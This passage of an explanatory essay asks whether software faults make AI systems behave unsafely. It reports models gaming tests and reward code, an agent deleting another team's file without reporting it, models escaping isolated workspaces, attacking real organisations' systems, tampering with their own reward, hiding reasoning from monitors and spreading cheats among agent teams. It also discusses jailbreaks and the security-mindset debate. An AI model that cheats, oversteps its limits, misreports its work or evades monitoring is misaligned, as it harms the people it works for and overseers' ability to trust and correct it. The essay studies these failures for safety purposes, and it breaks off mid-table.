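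So the mistyped number that ruined the junk filter, 0.59 instead of 0.95, is a poor example of how a trained model fails, because an error of that size in one weight of a large model would probably go unnoticed. But this tolerance preserves bad behaviour as well as good. If training has taught a model to flatter its users, a compressed copy will flatter them too. The failures that worry people most come from what a model has learned, and tolerance of small errors in the weights does not prevent them.

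### Small changes that someone chooses

The same arithmetic helps explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a network. A small colour photograph, 224 pixels on each side, contains about 150,000 numbers. If random noise shifts each number slightly, the effects mostly cancel, and their total is about 390 (√150,000) times the effect of one shift. An attacker who works out which way to shift each number can make the effects add up to about 150,000 times that of one. Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, but in a 2014 example, changes too faint for people to see made a network label a panda as a gibbon.

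Researchers call such inputs adversarial, and have tried for more than a decade to make networks immune to them. Jailbreaks are the equivalent for language models. Chang and colleagues included real jailbreaks in their safety training, and removed any test prompts that closely matched the training examples. Their models still tended to fail against the strongest attacks. Companies also add other safeguards, such as monitoring, so an attack that works on the model may still fail against the product.

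Of 91 attacks that disguise a request, the one that worked best on a given model was also the best on a model from another training run only 27 per cent of the time. A developer who blocks the most effective attack on this year's model cannot assume that next year's model will be most vulnerable to the same one.

### Does anything search for the flaws?

A rare fault may do no harm until something searches for it, as attackers do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Quintin Pope, who both write about AI safety, disagree about how far security experts' way of thinking applies to building an AI.

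Yudkowsky set out his view in a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). In it, a security expert imagines a program that accepts about 10²⁴⁰⁰ inputs and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Only one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is bad, so testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program may still find one.

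The expert adds that any process selecting strongly for some result can push a system into states that would almost never come up by chance, whether or not anyone means harm. A sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, extends the warning to new kinds of system under "potentially adverse optimization pressures". Yudkowsky concludes that developers of advanced AI should build a system that never searches for harmful options, rather than build one that does and try to block each option.

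Pope answers that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from computer security to apply. In security, a defence that stops 99 per cent of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt. A training method that gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time would keep working, because training does not adapt to defeat it. Pope accepts that users attack models after release and that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary. But the possibility of such an AI does not make today's training adversarial, and Pope thinks developers should try to avoid creating one.

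Pope also thinks an AI doesn't have to be immune to every bad input. Torture or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, and people deal with this by avoiding both. Pope suggests that a security mindset would be a terrible guide to raising children. A commenter on *My objections* replied that teaching does benefit from a security mindset, for example when teachers choose examples carefully so that pupils reliably infer the right rule.

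Pope is right that training contains no enemy, but Yudkowsky's argument does not need one. Suppose one answer in 10,000 happens to fool the reward code into giving full marks, and honest answers score slightly less. A developer who takes one answer at random will get the trick 0.01 per cent of the time. One who generates 10,000 answers and keeps the best-scoring will get it with probability:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

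If training strengthens whatever scored best, a fault that looked negligible in testing becomes normal behaviour. In an early case, training led a simulated bicycle to exploit a flaw by circling its target, with no attacker involved.

Pope's remedy is to avoid rewarding bad actions. He concedes that this is not easy, because the reward often comes from another trained model, and its makers do not know exactly what it rewards. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many flaws rewards have and how strongly training reinforces behavior that exploits them.

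If Yudkowsky is right, tricks that are rare at the start of training should become common by the end, and more capable models should find more of them. Closing one loophole should often lead training to another. If Pope is right, a method that works 99 per cent of the time on today's models should work about as often on their successors, and most serious failures should come from users who are trying to cause them. Developers could test this by training copies of one model for different lengths of time on the same imperfect reward, then asking people to grade the results. The test would support Pope if the grades kept rising with the reward, and Yudkowsky if they peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising.

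Pope also claims that the data shapes a model more than the details of training do. The results of Chang and colleagues support this only in part. The choice of text accounted for about half of the variation between models in how often jailbreaks worked, though the true share could be as low as 12 or as high as 70 per cent. Which jailbreaks worked depended mostly on the training run. Choosing the data may therefore give developers some control over how often a model fails, but much less over which jailbreaks it fails against.

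### What the analogy can bear

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that the book on AI by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offers parables and analogies in place of evidence. Pope's comparison with raising children is open to the same objection. But an analogy can be evidence when the two things compared fail for the same reasons.

Some of the reasons programs have faults apply at least as strongly to trained models. Both accept far more inputs than anyone can check, and the makers of both struggle to write down everything they want. The history of software therefore supports expecting a trained model to do some things its makers did not intend. That history also applies directly to the ordinary code that trains and runs the model.

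The history of software is much less useful for predicting how often a trained model will fail or how much harm it will do. Engineers can count the faults per thousand lines of a program, but they have no similar measure for a model because there is no agreement on what a fault in the weights would be. Many of the best-known disasters in ordinary software came from one small error in one place, the kind that networks tolerate best. Trained models also have flaws that ordinary programs mostly lack, such as learning the wrong pattern from good examples.

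People can also observe trained models directly, over billions of conversations, and those observations should count for more than any analogy with browsers. The analogy matters more for an AI that nobody has built yet, but if that AI is also a trained model, today's trained models are a closer comparison than ordinary programs.

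## Do faults in the surrounding code change how an AI behaves?

The third premise of the argument from imperfect software is that some faults will affect an AI's behaviour. A large model can tolerate an error in one of its weights, but ordinary code sets all the weights and runs the model for users. AI companies have described enough of their own mistakes for outsiders to trace several faults from the code to the model's behaviour.

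### A reversed sign

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained a language model to continue passages of text in ways that people would rate highly. Reward code gave each continuation a score, which combined the rating r that people were likely to give with a penalty for unnatural writing:

score = r − β × KL

KL measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from the original model's, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. Without the penalty, a model can drift into gibberish that happens to score well.

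*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes what happened when a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole score would have rewarded unnatural text as well as unpopular text, and the output would have been incoherent. But the same fault reversed the sign of the penalty too, which in effect put the penalty back to normal:

score = −r − β × KL

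The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would hate. The researchers had told their raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line.

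One wrong sign mattered so much because training used the score to adjust every weight, over and over.

The same project produced unintended behaviour without any fault in the code. A model trained to summarise news articles copied whole sentences from them 98 per cent of the time. In 84 per cent of comparisons, raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people, probably because copied sentences are easy to check. The ratings did not measure what the researchers had in mind.

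### Tasks that a model can cheat at

A training environment that rewards a model for repairing broken software is faulty if the software can pass its tests without being repaired. For example, a program can quit before any test runs and still report success. OpenAI found that a model had discovered two cheats that worked in nearly all of its training environments.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to repair an old version of a programming tool but downloaded a newer version and looked at its source code. The developers now have a separate AI agent search their environments for ways to cheat, close the ones it finds and repeat until it finds none. A stronger model might find more, as with the faults in Firefox.

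In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks in the company's own training environments also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this result at the UK government's AI Security Institute, using models that anyone can download. They chose programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 per cent of them, and left the models three ways to cheat. Some models' instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them. Other models had learned about the cheats earlier from some 70,000 artificial documents. For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with the cheats disabled.

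Most of the models learned to cheat, but the effect on their other behaviour was uneven. One small model misbehaved in 65 per cent of trials of a test called Frame Colleague, but in only 4 per cent of trials of a test about disrupting a monitor. A second training run of the same model, with a different random seed, gave 39 and 10 per cent. The largest model barely changed in one version of the experiment and behaved better in another. Two of the four models got somewhat worse just from reading the documents, before they had cheated. The most extreme misbehaviour came from a combination of methods that Golechha and colleagues accidentally ran because of a misconfiguration.

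Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 of the company's real environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated workspace, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor the company's public models went nearly as far. Because Anthropic picked the environments for their faults, the experiment shows what a badly neglected training run might produce rather than what a typical run would.

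Ordinary training had problems too. In February 2026 Anthropic staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also piling up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff changed the training environments and resumed training from a copy of the model saved three days earlier. By spring, Anthropic was making environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use, including cheats, broken tasks and misconfigurations. Automated monitors had flagged some of the faulty environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings.

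### Reasoning that reward code should not see

Leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers read this text, called a chain of thought (CoT), for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Developers therefore try to keep it out of the reward code's input. Suppose a model writes "I'll fake the test result" and then does so. If the reward code penalizes that sentence, the model may learn to omit it and still fake the result.

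Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's training episodes. Most of these episodes involved office tasks or operating a computer through its screen. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how the models reason. One of its tests asks a model to carry out a secret task without giving itself away. In runs with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about zero for earlier models to 3.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable in general, so the error may not have contributed to the increase.

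It was at least the second such error at the company, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. An earlier one exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's episodes. Redwood, an AI safety research group, guesses that the company would have found the larger error with a few hours' work, for instance by looking at 100 random samples of what the reward code received. The chance of 100 samples all missing an error in 8 per cent of episodes is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of catching the smaller error.

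Redwood Research also congratulated OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built a detector, scanned its past training runs, and disclosed that it too had accidentally let a grader, a model that scores other models' work, see a model's reasoning during training. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader handled 1.5 per cent of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the grader's scores. On the company's usual measure, the reasoning also remained about as useful for catching misbehaviour.

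Redwood was mostly reassured but still worried about rare events. Suppose the model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and was penalised each time. Since the error affected 1.5% of episodes, this would happen in 15 of every million, too few for OpenAI's checks to detect. In a very large training run, those penalties might still teach the model to stop mentioning that it wanted power. Redwood estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the error had suppressed evidence of this kind.

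### Faults in serving code

Serving code does not change the weights, so a fault in it affects behaviour only while that code is running. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests when it began on 5 August. Later that month, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally made the servers produce out-of-place words, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer.

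The hardest fault to find was in a compiler, the kind of program that the seL4 team originally had to assume was correct. Claude's servers pick each word from those to which the model gives the highest probabilities, and the compiler's shortcut for finding these words sometimes gave completely wrong results. For example, "Paris" could be missing from the list even if the model gave it a 95 per cent chance of coming next, and the server would then have to choose from unlikely words. Engineers had seen likely words disappear in December 2024 and added a workaround. The following August, they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler fault. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

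Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its tests had not caught the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. This tolerance for errors makes trained models sturdy, but it can also make faults in the surrounding code harder to notice. The faults made Claude's answers worse, but there is no sign that they made Claude pursue anything Anthropic had not intended.

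Serving code can do more damage when it changes a model's instructions. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that an update on 7 July had accidentally brought back some old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused the bot. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that the company first responded by removing posts and blocking hate speech before Grok could publish it. It later removed the old code.

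The old instructions may not be the whole explanation. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) reports that a few days earlier xAI had changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. If that change contributed, the specification was partly at fault, and perfect code would not have prevented the problem. Under either explanation, changed instructions were enough to bring out behaviour the model was already capable of.

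### Tests with an open internet connection

AI companies test how well their models can hack by asking them to break into a fictional organisation's computers on an isolated network. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that some of these networks were connected to the internet because Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had misunderstood each other. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In three cases, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

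The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI reported a break-in by OpenAI's own models, and then found three cases within two days, the earliest of which dated from April. A search of about 141,000 test records missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August.

The company believes none of this would have happened if the networks had been isolated. But the open connection does not explain why the models used it as they did. In July, Anthropic said the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, arguably with good reason. It took a harsher view in September, after replaying parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 stronger hints that the systems were real, it acknowledged a greater risk of harm but carried on much as before. It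 stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier events were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing, and that it was reckless about harm.

Other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it usually kept going when researchers replayed the case.

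Anthropic later recreated the faulty set-up in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, so the effect of the same configuration fault depended heavily on the model. A model can also misbehave without such a fault. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which Anthropic says it was intentionally given internet access.

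Training environments that reward cheating might have caused the misjudgement. Anthropic suspected in August that they had contributed, but the evidence so far is mixed. By September, Anthropic had found no single cause. Biased reasoning also had not become more common during training, although it probably would have if the environments had directly rewarded it.

### How the cases compare

| Fault | Effect on behaviour | How long it lasted or went unnoticed |
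|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward sign, 2019 | Taught the model to write explicit text | Until training ended |
| Environments open to cheating | Taught models to cheat, and sometimes worse | Days to most of a training run |
| Reasoning shown to reward code | Unknown | Training of three Claude models |
| Three faults in Claude's servers, 2025 | Lowered quality | 8 to 30 days |
| Old instructions restored to Grok, 2025 | Released offensive posts | 16 hours |
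| Internet left open during tests, 2026 | Released attacks on real systems | Up to about seven months |

Developers caught faults quickly when the effects were public and shocking. They took longest to catch faults involving the tests and the hidden reasoning, where nobody was looking at the right records.

Faults in training are also harder to undo. Claude's answers recovered when Anthropic reversed the changes to its servers, but correcting reward code does not correct a model that has already learned from it. Anthropic could undo three days of Mythos Preview's training because it had kept an earlier copy of the model, but it had already released Opus 4.6 when it disclosed the reasoning error. Redwood adds that developers train new models partly on the output of old ones, so a flaw can pass from one model to the next.

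The third premise is therefore correct in that some faults affect an AI's behaviour. The claim that every fault threatens safety is much less plausible. More than a tenth of Anthropic's training environments had problems, but its public models did not behave like the model it deliberately trained on faulty environments.

These cases cannot show what share of all faults affects behaviour, because companies describe only the faults they have found and consider worth explaining, and harmless ones rarely qualify. Most of the cases here come from Anthropic, which may publish more than its competitors. A company that has reported no such faults may not have looked for them, as OpenAI's late discovery suggests.

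## How often do current AI systems depart from what was intended?

Individual failures show that AI systems sometimes do things nobody intended, but estimating how often also requires counting the times nothing went wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 79 per cent of them negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent severe. The complaints are unverified. People also rarely post about an agent that did its job, so the same collection could have come from agents that fail one time in ten or one time in a million.

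Testers can get an actual rate by giving every model the same tasks and checking every run.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models in 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

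Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

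The rates below come from Gray Swan, some of them via InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
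| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating was normal for the last two models and unusual for the first few. But each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, which can hide large differences between them. A model that cheats 20 per cent of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 has the same average as a model that cheats 0.8 per cent of the time in all of them. A customer whose work resembled the one bad scenario would see much more cheating from the former.

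Testers also have to notice the cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants opportunities to cheat in a standard set of programming tasks, so that software can automatically detect when an agent takes one. An agent could presumably still cheat in a way that nobody planted.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its hacking tests. AISI defines cheating as going outside the scope of the test or breaking an explicit rule. The monitor may miss some cases, so AISI treats its results as lower bounds. The Decoder reports that every leading model the institute tested tried to cheat. Two of the models had not simply misunderstood what the testers wanted, since GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions before taking them, and Claude Mythos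 Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them.

### Cheating among agents that work together

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, and an agent's behaviour can depend on what its teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments on cheating, defined as getting past a task's automatic check without doing the task properly. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models, and the agents could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted.

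When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any example to follow. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

Vaid then changed only the cheat's label. Nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, and most copied one marked as rejected. Even after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated. This may be partly because agents can still learn how to cheat from a rejected example.

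The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

A separate case study followed 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. According to tbreak, they had honestly solved 37 problems when one agent's trick for fooling the automatic grader spread through their shared library. The group then cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents objected, for instance by auditing the fake proofs or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the others.

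It is less clear how strongly cheating spreads outside experiments. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of OpenAI agents that learned exploits from one another on a message board. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually easy to persuade.

A cheating rate measured on single agents can be a poor guide to how a team will behave. If 100 agents each cheat 1 per cent of the time and never communicate, on average one will cheat, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none will. If they can read each other's work, one agent's cheating may lead dozens of others to cheat. The risk of failure in Yampolskiy's example of a system that makes a billion decisions a second is easiest to calculate if failures are independent, but they are not independent among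 agents that can read each other's work.

### The same task, five times

Agents also get tasks wrong without cheating. How much trouble this causes depends partly on whether users can predict it.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 90 per cent of their attempts at ten tasks. The first always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at the tenth, while the second succeeds 90 per cent of the time at every task. Users of the first agent can learn to do the tenth task themselves, but users of the second have to check all its work.

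Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference separately from accuracy. If p is an agent's success rate on a task, then:

consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

The first agent scores 1, because p is either 1 or 0 on every task. The second scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. An agent that always fails also scores 1, since the formula measures only whether the agent gets the same result each time.

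The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. There were 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web, and 26 for a customer service agent. They also reworded the instructions, made some of the models' tools fail, and asked the models how confident they were in their work.

Accuracy rose quickly over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on the others. Agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Larger models were often less consistent than small ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

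Other results were better. Recent models' stated confidence matched their actual success rate more closely, and the newest ones broke far fewer of the customer service rules. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could make an agent seem acceptable even if it caused a catastrophe 1 per cent of the time.

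The study covers two sets of tasks and none of the models released in late 2026. It also shows that measured failure rates can be too high. Other researchers found mistakes in 24 of the customer service test's original 50 tasks, including wrong answers in the answer key, so an agent could solve a task correctly and still be marked as having failed. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose for all the agents, and their confidence looked much better justified.

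### Random and systematic failure

Suppose an agent is supposed to pay a bill of $100. One agent always pays $110. Another pays $90 half the time and $110 the other half. Both are always wrong by $10, but the first makes a systematic error and the second makes a random one. Statisticians separate the two like this:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the agent's average payment and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between the agent's payments and their average. For the first agent, bias² is 10² = 100 and variance is 0. For the second, the average payment is right, so bias² is 0 and variance is 100. An agent that pays $105 or $115 equally often has both kinds of error, with a bias² of 100 and a variance of 25.

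Random and systematic errors need different remedies. Averaging four independent attempts cuts the variance to a quarter but does not reduce bias. Systematic errors are easier to find in testing, because they happen every time, but every copy of the model will make them. An AI that pursued a goal of its own would also fail systematically, since its failures would tend to serve that goal.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which kind of failure to expect from more capable systems. Several of them worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme. The team measured the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence. This share is 0 for the agent that always pays $110, 1 for the agent that pays $90 or $110, and 25/125 = 0.2 for the third agent.

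Researchers gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini each question at least 30 times. The questions included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming tasks, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that was random. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but even on the same question, a model's errors were more random when it happened to reason for longer than usual, although its accuracy was about the same.

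If errors simply added up, we would expect the opposite. Suppose each of n steps adds the same systematic error b and an independent random error of typical size s. Bias² then grows as n²b² and variance only as ns², so systematic error should dominate in long tasks. One possible explanation is that an early random error changes what the model does next, so two attempts at the same task become increasingly different. Another is that, for some questions, more answers seem plausible after long reasoning than after a short look. The pattern would then partly reflect the questions rather than the models.

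The results for model size are mixed. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors, and the random share of those errors fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose slightly on the hardest ones. In an artificial task, networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias (consistent error) faster than variance (random error), which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

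A forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, accepts the paper's result about task length but disputes most of the rest. It argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as small ones. It also objects that the paper measures incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which doesn't show how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" while making hardly any errors, and a superintelligence that had taken control from humanity might get the same score. One of the paper's researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, that they had studied only whether a model's errors are the same from one attempt to the next, and that some of their writing had overstated what this meant for superintelligence.

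The critic is right that the evidence on size is too mixed to support a forecast. The study is also better evidence about honest mistakes than about cheating, because its questions had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues say that if training rewards the wrong thing, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve, and cheating is often an error of this kind. A model that cheats in 62.8 per cent of runs is not erring at random, and averaging over many runs would not remove the cheating.

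### What developers expect

Like OpenAI, Anthropic admits that its training is far from perfect. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have, the company warns that a version of Claude could have harmful values without knowing it. This is one reason the company asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct it.

Companies also publish a system card with each major model, a document that reports the results of safety tests. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored the model's work and found that it got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (single outputs) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception.

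These rates are far lower than those in the cheating tests, but an agent may produce 100 completions during one task. If it got around a restriction in 0.01 per cent of completions, independently each time, it would do so at least once in about 1 per cent of such tasks.

The rate also depends on how strongly the situation encourages misbehaviour. In a programming test that supplied the beginning of the model's work, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for the older Claude Opus 4.6. At the other extreme, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for cases in which misconfigured tests had let Claude attack real systems. The search found four cases, or one in 120 million transcripts, but a model presumably had the chance in very few of them.

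Models from a single company depart from what was intended one time in four or one time in 100 million, depending on what people count. Someone who wants to know how a system will behave in a particular job needs a rate from similar work.

### Where the rates may go

On this evidence, every model with published results fails sometimes, but frequent misbehaviour is not normal. People who expect steady improvement can point to the range of results in Gray Swan's test, where the worst model cheated 78 times as often as the best. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated about an eighth as often as its Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such large differences between models tested on the same tasks suggest that cheating is not simply a result of training in general and that developers' choices matter, although the test does not show which choices.

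Anthropic has also reported substantial progress on older tests, in which leading models had resorted to blackmail in some invented scenarios. People have so far been able to catch the failures that do occur. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. No agent in the listed incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

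But progress on one test does not always carry over to others. In the same follow-up to the blackmail tests, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its protective filters off, carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. Both results can be right because they concern different versions and different behaviour, but anyone who saw only one would get the wrong idea about OpenAI's models.

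No model scored zero either. The 25 scenarios cover very little of what people ask agents to do, and even a perfect score would not rule out failures too rare to show up in so few runs.

Longer tasks also raise the stakes. Suppose an agent cheats in 0.8 per cent of short tasks, and a company gives it a project made up of 50 of them. If the chance is the same and independent each time, the probability of at least one cheat is:

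1 − (1 − 0.008)⁵⁰ ≈ 33 per cent

To keep the risk for the whole project at 0.8 per cent, developers would have to cut the rate per task about fiftyfold, to 0.016 per cent. According to The Decoder, AISI has also warned that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stayed the same, because more capable models might find cheats that are more harmful and harder to detect.

Much of the disagreement about extrapolation is therefore about whether the failure rate or the work people hand over is changing faster. Testers could find out by giving successive models the same private scenarios, ranging from an hour's work to a month's. People would then check a sample of the runs for cheats that the monitors missed. If the failure rate for whole projects kept falling as the projects got longer, the optimists would have a strong case. If only the rate for short tasks fell, users might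 see as many failures as before, and in more important work.

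## Can guarantees be designed into an AI system?

Some researchers want to decide what an AI system must never do and then build it so that someone can prove it won't, rather than build it first and measure how often it fails. Bridges became safer in roughly this way. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent.

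Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which is checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee can be a proof that the AI never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it will. Without a world model, engineers can prove only facts about the AI's outputs, such as that it never sends a certain command. They need the model to prove facts about the effects of those outputs.

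Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Improvised tests are at level 1, and automated searches for bad behaviour are at levels 4 and 5. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. At level 8 the testers know how much they have not covered, at level 9 they have a proven limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is short enough for people to read. Most testing of today's language models is at level 5 or lower.

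### A power line and a small network

Suppose a town uses between 80 and 120 megawatts (MW) of electricity. A local generator supplies some of it, and a power line that overheats above 50 MW brings in the rest. A tiny neural network reads the demand d and sets the generator's output g:

g = 40 + 0.5 × max(0, d − 70) + 0.3 × max(0, d − 100)

Each "max" is one artificial neuron, which outputs zero until demand passes a threshold. The world model is a single equation, f = d − g, where f is the flow on the line. The specification is that f never exceeds 50 MW.

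Testing a thousand values of d would leave gaps between them, so a verifier works with ranges. Over the full range of demand, the first neuron outputs between 10 and 50 and the second between 0 and 20, which puts g between 45 and 71. The flow therefore cannot exceed 120 − 45 = 75 MW. This bound is correct but useless, because it combines the highest demand with the generator setting for the lowest demand.

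The verifier can do better by splitting the range at 100, where the second neuron switches on. Within each half the formula is a straight line:

- From 80 to 100 MW, f = 0.5d − 5, which runs from 35 to 45 MW.
- From 100 to 120 MW, f = 0.2d + 25, which runs from 45 to 49 MW.

This proves that the line never carries more than 49 MW for any demand in the range. The best verification tools also combine bounding with splitting, but a real network has far more neurons. If 1,000 of them could each be on or off, there could be up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ pieces to check. The tools succeed only when rough bounds settle most of the pieces at once.

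The proof depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | Where it enters | What happens if it is wrong |
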